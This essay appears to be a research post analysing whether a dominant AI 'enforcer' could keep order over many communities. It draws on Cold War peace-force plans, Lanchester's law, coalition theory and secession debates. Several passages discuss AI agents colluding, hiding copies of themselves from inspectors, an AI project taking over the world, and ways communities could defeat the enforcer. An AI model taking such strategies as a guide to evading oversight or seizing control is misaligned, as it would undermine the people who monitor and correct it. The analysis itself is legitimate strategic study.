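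The idea became official policy in the US Department of State's *Freedom From War* (1961), a plan for disarmament in three stages. In the first, the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their armed forces to 2.1 million men and stop making material for nuclear weapons. In the second, they would cut their forces further, and the United Nations would set up a permanent Peace Force. By the end of the third, states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, and no state would have the military power to challenge the Peace Force.

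Under this plan, the enforcer's lead would come mostly from disarming its members. The Peace Force could be fairly small as long as everyone else had almost no weapons. *World Peace through World Law*, a proposal by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn to rewrite the UN Charter, shows this clearly. It too would have replaced national armies with a world force, abolishing all national military forces in steps over ten years, according to Baratta in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*. The world force would have numbered 200,000 to 600,000, according to Johnstone (2020) in *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service*.

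Even the larger figure is less than a third of the 2.1 million soldiers that each superpower would have kept after the first stage of the American plan. Counting only soldiers, a superpower with that many would beat a force of 600,000 in 78% of wars with k at 1 and in 92% with k at 2. The Peace Force would have been safe only once disarmament was nearly complete. Internal order is also a loose standard. A country of 200 million with two armed police officers per thousand people would have 400,000 officers, which is in the same range as the world army. They would lack heavy weapons, but a large industrial country could make those weapons.

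Clark and Sohn also worried about the force's loyalties. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), from a study for the American disarmament agency, reports that they would have limited any one country's nationals to 3% of the force, so that at least 34 countries would have had to supply soldiers. Citizens of the twelve most populous countries could not have served in the top command, and the force could not have had bases in those countries. Sohn suggested easily defended islands such as Malta, Iceland and Zanzibar. The study calls it odd that a force supposed to be stronger than anyone should need so much protection, and it objects that a world peace force would be too central to politics to be kept at the margins. It favors the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of stationing the force inside the large industrial countries.

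The two schemes guard against different dangers. Troops stationed near a country's arms factories could occupy them soon after that country began to rearm, whereas troops on Zanzibar would have to invade. But troops in the middle of a great power are easier for it to seize, a danger that Bloomfield raised in 1963. A government that captured the force would take much of the enforcer's strength for itself, as a successful hacker would.

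Schelling had been raising doubts about such a force for some years. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, he remarked that people had given little thought to what weapons a world authority would need. He asked whether anyone would believe that an authority relying on massive retaliation would devastate a country over a modest breach of the rules. A surprise attack might also cripple the authority, and it might lack the collective resolve to make a terrible decision in response to a series of small encroachments, as some people feared NATO would.

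These doubts affect what should count as the enforcer's strength. If a surprise attack could destroy 90% of its forces, it could wipe out a tenfold lead. A weapon too terrible to use against a small offender adds nothing to the enforcer's strength in a small dispute, although it may matter a great deal in a big one. For example, an enforcer with only nuclear missiles could be overwhelmingly powerful and still fail to stop one town from annexing its neighbour's reservoir.

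Schelling returned to the problem in *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), which deals with how a world force should handle the industrial powers, formerly nuclear, in a disarmed world. He warned against expecting an ideal strategy, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had struggled to devise one even in the familiar world of armed rivals. He also noted that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too politically sensitive. A world force would have even more trouble planning openly, because it might have to invade some of the powers funding it. An AI enforcer could draw up such plans without anyone's permission, but doing so might itself alarm its members.

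The force would have to choose between acting early, on ambiguous evidence of rearmament, and waiting until it faced a real army. Sohn described a different fallback in the same issue of Daedalus, in an article on enforcing an arms control treaty through courts and sanctions. He thought economic sanctions should be enough against most states. They might fail against a superpower, and then the other states would have to rearm until they had restored the balance. For a patchwork, this would amount to giving up on the enforcer. Its peaceful members would have to arm against the offender, which would cause suspicion, and the enforcer would then have to deal with several well-armed communities instead of one.

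In *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (1963), the political theorist Hans Morgenthau argued that any police force must be reliable and effective. A reliable force is loyal to the political authorities and shares their ideas of law and justice. Its effectiveness depends on how its power compares with that of the people likely to break the law. A city can have a small police force because most residents usually obey the law and offenders mostly act separately. Likewise, an enforcer facing a handful of restless members could be much smaller than one facing hundreds, especially if the restless members could combine.

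The Holy Roman Empire, whose history Morgenthau draws on, once tried to police a member and failed. In 1757 it sent an army with contingents from many of its states against Frederick the Great of Prussia. At Rossbach, this army and its French allies outnumbered Frederick's by about two to one, but he routed them in under two hours. The contingents had little practice fighting together, and some of their Protestant soldiers preferred Frederick's cause to the emperor's. Scott Alexander's UniGov, whose military is also made up of its members' contributions, could easily have the same problems. National armies can have divided loyalties too. In 1961 the French government disbanded three parachute regiments that had joined a revolt by generals in Algeria.

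An AI enforcer might avoid the problem of divided loyalties, because all its units would share the right goals if its makers succeeded in giving it those goals. It would then meet half of Morgenthau's requirement of reliability, which is loyalty to the authorities. The other half, agreement about law and justice, is harder to meet in a patchwork, where communities disagree about justice by design. Some communities may see an enforcer that is perfectly loyal to one conception of justice as a foreign army.

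Stanley Hoffmann raised a related objection in *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (1963), taking it from his fellow political scientist Inis Claude. A rebel group facing a world government would be like a national minority facing its own government, not like a single criminal facing the police. A minority in revolt has leaders, land and people who will shelter it, and it may see the police as invaders, whereas a criminal has no territory and his neighbours are usually glad to see him arrested. Clark and Sohn hoped to avoid this problem by holding individuals responsible. As Baratta describes their scheme, world courts could try even a head of government. This might work where the citizens disliked what their leader had done, but it would not work well against a devout community whose members all wanted the forbidden weapons, because another leader would always replace the one on trial.

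Hoffmann also observed that the traditional way of restraining a great power that got out of line, in which the others gathered against it, would fail if that power had weapons of mass destruction. A community with such weapons could deter the enforcer by threatening more damage than the enforcer would accept, even if the contest success function gave the community almost no chance of winning. This danger depends on whether the enforcer can intercept the weapons, survive them, or stop the community from getting them, and very little on the enforcer's lead in troops or computing power.

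None of this was tested in practice, although in September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a statement that covered inspection, a UN peace force and the abolition of national armies. Baratta, who is sympathetic to world federalism, thinks the insecurity of a world without law overwhelmed the agreement, and that the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's assassination and the war in Vietnam then made people forget it. The UN forces of those years were much more modest. One patrolled the Gaza Strip and the Sinai, and another, in the Congo, brought the UN close to bankruptcy.

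### Does anyone challenge a power that is far enough ahead?

The enforcer could manage with a much smaller lead if its members never tried to match it. The political scientist William Wohlforth made a claim of this kind about the United States in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). States normally balance against a leading power by arming or making alliances to offset its strength. Wohlforth argued that they stop trying once one state's capabilities are too great to counterbalance, because they can see that they would lose. The rivalry for first place, which had caused many earlier wars, then disappears. He thought the United States was well beyond this threshold, since it led in economic, military and technological power all at once and was an ocean away from its likely challengers.

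If he was right, the threshold is surprisingly low. The American economy was then only about twice the size of Japan's, the next largest. America's lead in military spending was several times greater, but still far below the hundredfold or thousandfold lead that an enforcer might need to survive a millennium of challenges. Most of the safety would come from rivals choosing not to mount a challenge. In 2002 the American government made it an official aim to keep its forces so strong that no adversary would build up its own to match them.

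In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Christopher Layne replied that states may respond to a dominant power by building enough military strength to act without its permission, without preparing to fight it. He called this leash-slipping. He also expected other powers to keep growing until the American lead was gone. China's record since then supports him more than Wohlforth. China grew while avoiding a direct contest for a long time, and its navy now has more ships than America's.

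Both men could be right about a patchwork. A big lead may deter communities from an open challenge without slowing the growth of one that is willing to wait. Leash-slipping would especially tempt communities that joined to live by their own rules. Unlike the United States with China, an enforcer could cap a member's power before it became a rival. The lower the threshold, the looser those caps could be. But the threshold depends on what the communities believe about their chances, and a visible lead of any size might fail to deter a community with a secret weapon, or a mistaken faith in one.

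### Leads between AI developers in 2026

An enforcer that grew out of one of today's AI projects would probably begin with a small lead, because AI developers in late 2026 are only months apart. How much stronger that lead would make it depends on the pace of AI progress.

Suppose a developer's strength doubles every six months. A developer three months ahead of its rival would then be only 1.4 times as strong, and with k at 2 the rival would still win a third of contests. The developer would need a 20-month lead to be ten times as strong. If progress sped up so that strength doubled every month, a three-month lead would make the developer eight times as strong, and the rival's chance of winning a single contest would fall to 1.5%.

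## Could communities combine against the enforcer?

How much communities would gain by fighting the enforcer together depends on the kind of fighting. The standard calculation comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who wrote about air power during the First World War.

### Lanchester's square law

*Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) argues that numbers matter more in modern combat than in ancient combat. A swordsman fights roughly one opponent at a time, so a general who brings twice as many men can't put many more of them to use at once. If 1,000 swordsmen face 1,000 equally good opponents, it hardly matters whether the opponents come all at once or in two groups of 500. With guns, several men can fire at the same target, so the larger force does more damage and each of its members comes under less fire.

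If two equally well-armed forces number b and r, each loses men at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

db/dt = −cr and dr/dt = −cb

It follows that b² − r² stays the same throughout the battle, so a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it meets one after the other, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies join up first, they have nearly twice the larger army's fighting strength and would destroy it with about 49,000 men left.

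If an enforcer of strength 10 fights ten communities of strength 1 in turn, it ends with a strength of √(100 − 10), or about 9.5. If the ten fight together and are equally effective, the two sides destroy each other. If only five fight together, they are all lost and the enforcer is left with about 8.7, so half the communities do much less than half the damage. Even without repairs between battles, the enforcer could fight almost a hundred such communities one at a time before it was worn out, but it would need a strength of 100 to match a hundred fighting together.

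A smaller force needs disproportionately better weapons to match a larger one. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen. It takes 250 of these gunners, rather than 63, to replace 1,000 riflemen, because the enemy can aim at each gunner the fire it would have divided among four riflemen. By the same reasoning, an enforcer outnumbered ten to one by the communities would need machines a hundred times as effective as their weapons to match them.

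The law assumes that each side can aim at particular targets, and Lanchester noted that it fails when troops fire blindly into an area. It is also a poor guide to cyberattacks, because ten hackers who find the same flaw may achieve no more than one. Applying the law to a coalition also assumes that allies fight as well together as a single army would, which is optimistic. The imperial army, for example, lost at Rossbach despite having plenty of men.

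### Free riders, informers and favours

Even if communities would gain as a group by rebelling, each may prefer to let the others do it, because defeating the enforcer would also free those that didn't take part. The economist Gordon Tullock made this argument about human revolutions in *The Paradox of Revolution* (1971), and concluded that people join mainly for what they personally expect to gain or avoid.

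The more communities there are, the more each is tempted to let the others fight. Take the ten communities again, with the chance of victory depending on the square of each side's strength. If nine have joined, they have a 45% chance, and the tenth would raise it to 50%. Joining is worthwhile for the tenth only if victory is worth about 19 times what it would lose by taking part. If a thousand small communities had the same total strength, the last to join would need victory to be worth about 2,000 times what it would lose. Rebels can counter this by keeping the spoils for those who fight, or by threatening those who don't. But a coalition that promises its members other people's land gives everyone else a reason to help the enforcer.

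Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each community has a 5% chance of informing, a plot among three stays secret 86% of the time, but one among fifty only 8% of the time. The enforcer can make informing more likely by pardoning and rewarding the first community to come forward, as competition authorities do with price-fixing companies. It would have to check each report, though, because a reward also tempts communities to falsely accuse neighbours they dislike.

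The enforcer can defeat a coalition by detaching just enough of its members. If communities of strength 3, 4 and 5 are plotting against an enforcer of strength 10, it only has to detach the weakest, because the other two then have a combined strength of 9. It could offer that community a larger share of some common resource, or threaten to punish whoever moves first. Human rulers constantly use such tactics, and often govern worse as a result. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, give two common examples: dictators give loyalists jobs that require competence, and they restrict the media even though their bureaucracies then work less well. An enforcer that rewarded one community for its loyalty would also break its promise to treat communities alike. If the reward was permission to grow, the enforcer might also be creating its next challenger.

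### Fear of one's allies

A community that helps overthrow the enforcer must then live beside the others that took part, with nobody to protect it from them. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this kind of fear in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else and rule alone. No promise is binding, so part of the winning group can then do the same to the rest. Everybody foresees this, so nobody joins a group that would later expel them. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that could expel the others and would itself hold together afterwards.

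Suppose the enforcer has a power of 10 and three members have 3, 4 and 5. Together they have 12, so they can win. After winning, any two could expel the third. But if the members with 4 and 5 expelled the one with 3, the one with 5 could then expel its partner. The member with 4 foresees this, so it refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. The three therefore stay together, and each can join the rebellion safely.

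If the members have 2, 3 and 7, the total is the same and the rebellion still needs all three, because 3 and 7 together only equal the enforcer's power. But after a victory, the strongest member would have more power than the other two combined and could expel both, so the two weaker communities should not join.

According to this model, the enforcer has to be stronger than any coalition that would hold together after winning. If three communities have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, it needs more than 12. If they have 2, 3 and 7, it needs only a little more than 7. Coalitions are therefore more dangerous to the enforcer when power is spread evenly. An uneven spread is dangerous too, because the community with 7 could match the enforcer on its own by growing 43%. If the enforcer held that community down to 5 while its neighbours grew to 3 and 4, it would have one less strong rival, but the three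 communities could then form a coalition that would hold together.

Adding members does not always make a coalition more stable. When members are almost equal in power, the model's self-enforcing coalitions have 1, 3, 7, 15 or more members, where each size is one more than twice the previous one. A coalition of four can't hold together, because three members would expel the fourth and be safe afterwards. Coalitions of five and six fail for the same reason. Seven can hold together, because it would take at least four members to expel the rest, and no group of four, five or six would last. Ten such communities could defeat an enforcer with the strength of nine, but seven of them would then expel the other three. Relying on this instability to protect the enforcer would be rash, because real communities do not know each other's strength so exactly, and ten that misjudged their prospects could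 still defeat the enforcer before their coalition broke up.

The coalition of 3, 4 and 5 is also less secure than it looks, because its members' relative power changes. If the strongest member grew 5% a year faster than its partners, it would outweigh the two combined in about seven years. Advanced AI could shorten that period. The LessWrong post *freeing thucydides* notes that faster change usually makes it harder for rivals to rely on each other's promises, though it gives them more reason to negotiate.

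The war would also change the balance. By Lanchester's law, a force of 12 that destroys a force of 10 has only 6.6 left. If the losses fell mostly on one member, it might not survive even if the alliance won, so each would like the others to lead the attack. Soviet leaders suspected Britain and the United States of similar motives in the Second World War, when the two put off invading France until 1944. Whichever rebel first captured the enforcer's machines could become the new enforcer, so the allies would have to destroy the machines or trust each other not to seize them.

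The model leaves out the enforcer's past conduct, which can count in its favour. In the model, players treat any stronger party as a threat, so a weak community has as much to fear from the enforcer as from an ambitious ally. But if the enforcer has left its members alone for a century, a weak community has good reason to prefer it to allies who have promised to behave well after the war. An enforcer that bullied its members would lose this advantage.

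### Could AIs trust each other more than people do?

AI might remove much of the protection the enforcer gets from its members' distrust of one another. The cryptographer Wei Dai gave the main reason in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?* (2008). Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which leaves them with managers and employees who pursue their own interests. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid the problem with merging by building a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of theirs, then handing over all their information and property to it. Each would only have to check the new AI while it was being built, which should be much easier than checking what code an existing rival is running. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

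If the communities with strengths of 2, 3 and 7 merged, handing their weapons and factories to one AI that pursued an agreed mixture of their goals, no separate member with 7 would remain to expel the others. The coalition that distrust had ruled out would become possible, and the enforcer would again need a strength of more than 12. If merging were easy for everyone, the enforcer would need to be stronger than all its members combined.

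Economists often assume this degree of unity to simplify their models. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) treats a coalition that has signed a binding agreement as a single player with no internal politics, and acknowledges that this assumption needs to be examined separately. Without it, economists have to explain why members comply, and they usually point to the threat of punishment. Merged AIs would nearly satisfy the assumption.

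The would-be partners would still have to agree on how much weight each would get, and the strongest would want more than the others were willing to give. In *Does the grand coalition form?*, the members settle the division when they sign and never reopen it. The paper suggests that allowing them to renegotiate would change some of its results materially. Communities that grew at different rates would have good reasons to renegotiate, but a merged AI that let them do so would bring back the distrust that existed before they merged.

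Checking the new AI may also be harder than Dai expected. Developers today train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' goals, and nobody can reliably read those goals from a system's inner workings. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines the ability to make commitments as the ability to give others an accurate picture of one's future behaviour. A community that handed over one AI but hid a copy in a mine would give its partners a false picture. The partners would therefore have to inspect each other's territory as well as software, without the enforcer noticing.

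Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. They would need a way to check that everyone had done so, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. He suspected that the process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. In a patchwork, the obvious trusted third party is the enforcer, which would be unlikely to help communities combine against it.

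Human control is another obstacle. Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* observes that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that doesn't. A community would have to give up control of its AI to make it a fully reliable partner. Some communities might accept this, but it would undercut the independence they were seeking.

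Communities could have an AI enforce an agreement between them instead of merging. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that rivals who don't know which of them will win should prefer agreeing to share power over gambling on taking all of it. It suggests that AI could help by monitoring such deals and acting as an arbiter that both sides trust. Rebels who are similarly uncertain could agree in advance how to divide power after the enforcer falls. One reader objected that powerful parties have often broken their deals, and that the hard part is making them keep deals after the balance of power shifts. An AI that could force the strongest rebel to keep its word would need more power than that rebel. The rebels would then have built a second enforcer, which would not help a community that wanted none.

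### Could the enforcer detect a plot?

The same technology could help the enforcer. A trustworthy AI could examine a community's secrets and report only whether they included a plot, so an honest community could prove its innocence without revealing its medical records or industrial designs. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* predicts that secure AI intermediaries of this general kind would greatly improve monitoring. It also warns that tools for confidential cooperation could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. The enforcer would have an advantage because it could inspect openly, while conspirators would have to verify each other in secret. But it might have to restrict private communication between communities to keep that advantage.

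Existing methods against cartels offer some guidance. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) reviews methods people have used against collusion, including sanctions, monitoring and leniency for whistleblowers, and discusses how they might apply to AI agents. It cites evidence that groups of AI agents can develop collusive strategies like those of human firms. It also identifies difficulties that human investigators rarely face. Coordination may emerge among many agents without any one of them being responsible, and people can easily copy or modify an agent. A community could delete the copy that had negotiated with its allies, and the enforcer would then have no witness to offer leniency.

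A third difficulty mentioned in the paper is telling collusion apart from useful cooperation. This could be the worst one for a patchwork, where communities would constantly trade, share research and build things together. Suppose they have 100,000 joint projects, of which 100 are plots. A detector that catches 99% of plots and wrongly flags 1% of innocent projects would find 99 plots and raise 999 false alarms. About ten in eleven investigations would be of innocent people. If those people resented being investigated, some might start plots of their own.

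### Experiments with people and AI agents

Little of this has been tested directly, but experimenters have studied how people form groups when nobody keeps order. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that people without a government would form protective associations, whose members defend each other. He expected one association in each area to eventually absorb the rest, because people want the strongest protector. If he was right, communities might gradually form one large alliance without anyone planning a revolt.

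Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested this on 72 students at George Mason University in 12 sessions of six. Each student began with between 19 and 29 units, depending on their quiz score. A unit earned a small amount of money every second unless its owner turned it into offence or defence. Attacks pitted one student's offence against another's defence, with k at 1 in the contest success function, and a successful attacker working alone took one unit. In half the sessions, students could also form groups, which pooled their defence automatically and could pool their offence if members chose to. Each session lasted 40 minutes, but the students didn't know this in advance.

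The experimenters measured efficiency as the share of units that were earning money instead of serving as weapons or defences. It averaged 27.7% with groups and 35.1% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that groups made things worse, but there was no sign that they helped. The students also didn't steadily gather into one association. In one session, all six joined the same group, went on robbing each other, and then split up. In another, five students pooled their defences so well that the sixth could no longer rob them.

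Two of the six sessions with groups reached full cooperation. In one, two groups of three agreed to a truce after a member asked the other side to give up its offensive units as a sign of good faith. In the other, a well-coordinated group that had been plundering everyone else invited the rest to join it. Smith and colleagues credit the cooperation to leaders who kept urging the others to stop fighting. They also suspect that groups encouraged students to think in terms of us and them. Students used the words "they" and "them" about ten times per session with groups and about twice per session without groups.

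The results are mildly reassuring for an enforcer, because the students found it hard to unite even when they could all see that fighting cost them money. But they had no common enemy, and having one often makes people unite. Their agreements weren't binding, a group couldn't expel a member, and they earned an average of only $14.50, plus a fee for turning up. Communities with years to plan and their survival at stake might be much better at uniting.

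AI agents have also formed a common authority in simulation. *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) placed agents run by a language model in a world where they had to compete to survive. They fought at first, as Thomas Hobbes expected people without a government to do, and later submitted to a single ruler and lived in peace. The model's training data probably included a great deal about Hobbes, so the agents may have reproduced a familiar story. The agents were also choosing a ruler to escape disorder, whereas members of a patchwork would be deciding whether to overthrow one that already kept the peace.

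## What happens if a community secedes?

A community that could not defeat the enforcer might ask to be left alone. It would keep its land and machines, stop paying taxes, send the inspectors home and promise to attack no one.

### Why allow exit but not secession?

Nozick and Alexander protect a person's right to leave but not a community's right to secede, which seems inconsistent. If each of a town's ten thousand residents may leave, it isn't obvious why they can't all leave together and keep the town.

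Unlike an emigrant, a seceding majority takes territory with it, including the homes of neighbours who voted to stay. Secession also removes the authority that makes it possible for residents to leave. In the Slate Star Codex Abridged essay, Alexander imagines conservative Christians whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and be living somewhere that suits her the next day, and if nowhere else appeals, the capital takes everyone. If her parents' community seceded, the embassy would close and the community would decide whether she could leave.

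But the option to leave is less useful in a worldwide patchwork than it is today. Someone who emigrates from France mostly escapes French law, but someone whose complaint is about the enforcer can't escape it by moving within the patchwork, and only secession would help.

### Two views of the right to secede

Philosophers disagree about when a group may break away without the government's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* separates the question of whether a group does wrong by leaving from the question of whether others have a duty to let it go, which people often confuse. A community could therefore do nothing wrong by declaring independence even if the enforcer may rightly stop it.

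The philosopher Allen Buchanan treats secession much like revolution, as a last resort against serious injustice. He lists three injustices that can justify it: genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and the persistent violation of an agreement that gave a group self-government within the state. More recently he has considered adding a fourth, a government's refusal to negotiate self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it.

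Suppose a community's only complaint is that the enforcer limits its computing power. If it accepted the limit when it joined, it has no right to secede on Buchanan's view, because nobody has massacred, annexed or cheated it. If the enforcer promised full self-government and imposed the limit fifty years later, the community could say that the enforcer had broken an autonomy agreement. It would also have a better case if it had never agreed to join, which is quite likely if the enforcer grew out of an AI project that took over the world. The Baltic republics had a similar claim when they left the Soviet Union in 1991, because it had annexed them in 1940. Whether a community may secede therefore depends largely on how the patchwork began, what its founders promised, and who decides whether the enforcer has kept those promises. Buchanan's right may be of little use to a community if the enforcer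 makes that decision.

Christopher Wellman, another philosopher, thinks a group may secede even if it has suffered no injustice, as long as a majority in the territory votes for independence and both the new state and the remaining one can function. He argues that a state's claim to territory rests on what it does there, such as keeping order and protecting people's rights. If the residents can do these things themselves and the state can manage without their land, its claim is too weak to stop them from leaving.

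On this view, the community with the computing limit may well be free to leave, but a secession could stop the enforcer from doing its job. Losing a farming village would hardly affect it, but it might be unable to protect anyone from a community that left and then built weapons in secret. Departures also add up. Suppose a hundred communities pay equal shares for an enforcer that needs 60% of its original budget to keep the peace. It can still do so after forty of them leave, but not after one more does, even though that community has as good a claim to leave as the others had.

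Wellman's critics worry about this sort of splintering. He replies that running a state is hard and that smaller groups are less likely to manage it. Advanced AI would weaken this reply, because a town of five thousand could have AI systems run its courts, hospitals and defences.

The Encyclopedia entry argues that neither theory fits every case, because both neglect risk. Norway left Sweden in 1905 without any fighting, and it would have been unreasonable for Sweden to demand proof of serious injustice first. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s set off a terrible war, which people who knew the region's history had reason to expect. The entry concludes that Wellman's view suits low-risk cases and Buchanan's high-risk ones. If a departure is likely to cause massive violence, outsiders have no duty to stand aside, so the group has no right to secede.

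In a patchwork, a community's right to leave would then depend on what it owns. A village of potters could leave whenever it liked, but an equally peaceful community with a large AI project would need a serious grievance. The communities that most want to escape the enforcer's limits on technology are likely to pose the most risk by leaving, so they would have the weakest claim to do so.

Secessionists might describe themselves as a permanent minority, a group whose basic values the political system will always reject. People who lose a vote in a democracy can console themselves that they may win a later one, but a permanent minority can't. The entry's example is a group that wants a theocracy in a country that firmly separates church and state. The philosopher Anna Stilz thinks such groups often deserve more self-government, but that most have no claim to independence. In a patchwork, theocrats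 already have their theocracy. If they still object to the enforcer, the only further self-government they could get is the powers that the enforcer exists to withhold.

### The threat to leave as a limit on the centre

There is also an economic case for allowing secession. A different Buchanan, the economist James Buchanan, argued with Roger Faith in 1987 that the threat of secession limits how much a central government can extract from its members. Suppose a community produces 100 a year inside the patchwork and would have 85 a year outside it, after paying for its own defence. If it can leave freely, the enforcer can't take more than 15 a year without giving it a reason to go. Losses from caps count towards that 15 along with taxes, so if a cap on computing costs the community 12 a year, the enforcer can collect at most 3 in taxes.

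*The Theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)* points out that their analysis wrongly neglects how political separation affects markets, and therefore private incomes. If the community in the example also lost customers by leaving, it might have only 70 outside, so the enforcer could take up to 30. A community that trades heavily with its neighbours is therefore easier to exploit than one that makes everything itself.

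A central authority that gives good value has little to fear from secession. The economist David Friedman compares easy secession to tax competition, which discourages high taxes only when they are spent on things of no value to the people who pay them. But a community strong enough to have 97 outside would pay at most 3 to stay, however much its neighbours valued having it inspected. The communities most able to manage alone would therefore get the best terms, although they are also the ones an enforcer most needs to watch.

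A right to secede can make a difference even if nobody uses it. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) shows this with a model of two states that produce more together than apart. Each year one state is in charge and proposes how to divide the output. The other can accept, obstruct or, if there is a right to secede, leave.

Suppose each state would produce 100 a year alone and the two would produce 240 together. Obstruction costs each of them 20 a year. The stronger state is in charge 85% of the time, and in those years it only has to offer the weaker one 80, which is what the weaker one would get by obstructing. In the other years the weaker state gets 160. Its average is 92, less than the 100 it would have alone, so it refuses to join. The stronger state could promise to be more generous, but nothing would make it keep the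 promise. Now suppose the weaker state can leave at a one-off cost of 5. If a year's delay reduces the value of income by 5%, the stronger state has to offer about 90 to prevent secession. This raises the weaker state's average to just over 100, so it joins and both gain.

Leventoglu and her colleagues found only four national constitutions with an explicit right to secede, those of Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Exit clauses are much more common in international treaties, appearing in 60% of a random sample of 142. One explanation the researchers give is that states can usually leave a treaty in practice, whereas members of a federation may expect the others to stop them. Burma's minority peoples insisted on a right to secede before they would join the new federation, and its 1947 constitution included one. The army seized power in 1962, partly to keep the country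 from breaking up, and nobody ever used the clause.

An enforcer with a decisive advantage could ignore a secession clause even more easily than the Burmese army did. If its makers could build an AI that reliably respected the clause, and members could check that it would, the promise might be more credible than one from generals. Without such checks, the right to secede would give a weak community very little bargaining power.

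### Should the founders put the right in writing?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that a constitution should not include a right to secede. He thought members would stop doing the hard work of persuading each other, because they could leave whenever they lost a vote, or threaten to leave and so veto whatever the majority wanted. If one community's departure would cost the others 30 a year in lost taxes and extra patrols, that community could demand nearly 30 a year to stay, even if it paid only 10 in tax. Its neighbours would notice if the demand succeeded. Real communities can also bluff, which doesn't work in the two-state model because each side knows what the other would gain by leaving.

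A right to secede could discourage cooperation even before any community threatened to leave. The enforcer might hesitate to build its best chip factory in a community that was free to leave and take the factory with it, and communities might avoid sharing a power grid for the same reason. Sunstein preferred to protect minorities by means other than a right to secede, such as federalism, entrenched rights and judicial review.

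Allen Buchanan replied that a constitution can make secession difficult without forbidding it, for example by requiring a supermajority vote and a waiting period. Ethiopia's constitution requires both. A waiting period would let tempers cool and give the enforcer time to inspect, but the community could also grow during it. If the community's resources doubled every six months and the enforcer's doubled every year, then after a three-year wait the community would be eight times as strong relative to the enforcer as when it applied.

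Leaving it unclear whether communities may secede could be worse than either allowing or forbidding it. Ginsburg (2019) found that constitutional ambiguity helps secessionist movements win support and leads to more violence, without making the movements more likely to succeed. The disputes over Catalonia and Iraqi Kurdistan fitted this pattern. Ginsburg recommends that drafters address secession explicitly, which Nozick and Alexander did not do.

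Even a seemingly empty ban on secession can have an effect. Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional secession clauses*, analyse a three-member game with two stable patterns. In one, a disadvantaged member secedes and the others let it go. In the other, it stays because it expects them to punish it for leaving. Members can learn from a secession clause which pattern to expect. This would matter most in a patchwork like Alexander's, where the members supply the army and each has to guess whether the rest will send troops. It would matter less under an enforcer with its own machines, which could punish a secession alone.

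### What other communities learn from a departure

Once a community secedes, the enforcer can no longer inspect it. Its neighbours can't tell whether it is building missiles, and the cautious ones will prepare in case it is. If the enforcer let the community leave, others may conclude that they could leave too.

The risk that others will follow gives the enforcer a reason to fight for a community that wouldn't be worth a war on its own. Suppose the enforcer would lose 30 units of value by fighting to keep one community, and only 10 by letting it go. If letting it go gave each of twenty others a 20% chance of following, the enforcer could expect to lose four more communities, bringing its total loss to 50. It would then lose less by going to war. With these numbers, this holds whenever more than ten others might follow, and a patchwork might have thousands of communities.

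Human governments may reason this way. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. She ranked government responses from no accommodation, through reforms that did not affect territory and then territorial autonomy, to independence. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement when the country had more ethnic groups that might make their own demands later, and when the land that might be disputed was more valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were also less likely to face a second or third. In a later book, Walter argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from trying to secede.

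Later research casts doubt on the first of these findings. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, compiled a new list of 464 movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012. The list Walter used contained 148 movements, 55% of which had been violent at some point, compared with 30% on the new list over the same years. In Walter's data, each additional ethnic group had an estimated effect of −0.10 on accommodation, on the scale of her statistical model. With the new data, the estimate shrank to −0.04 or −0.01, depending on the version, and was no longer statistically significant.

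Sambanis and colleagues also looked closely at a random sample of 106 movements. About 80% had won at least one concession, so governments are less unyielding than Walter's theory suggests. But of the 303 concessions in the sample, 242 involved autonomy and only 10 granted independence.

Concessions to one group seem to encourage others to rebel when the first group won them by fighting. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, studied ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013. Territorial concessions led to further rebellions only if the government had granted them after fighting, and only among groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in central government. In India in the 1950s, for example, Nehru's government made concessions on regional autonomy only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups then asked for autonomy, but they didn't take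 up arms. From the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists, and violent movements spread through the north-east. A rebel leader there said in 1989 that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

If this holds for a patchwork, an enforcer that is going to let a community leave should do so before any shooting starts. Because the communities would all have autonomy, they would also be less rebellious than the groups Bormann and Savun worry about. But they might have no share in central power if the centre were a machine.

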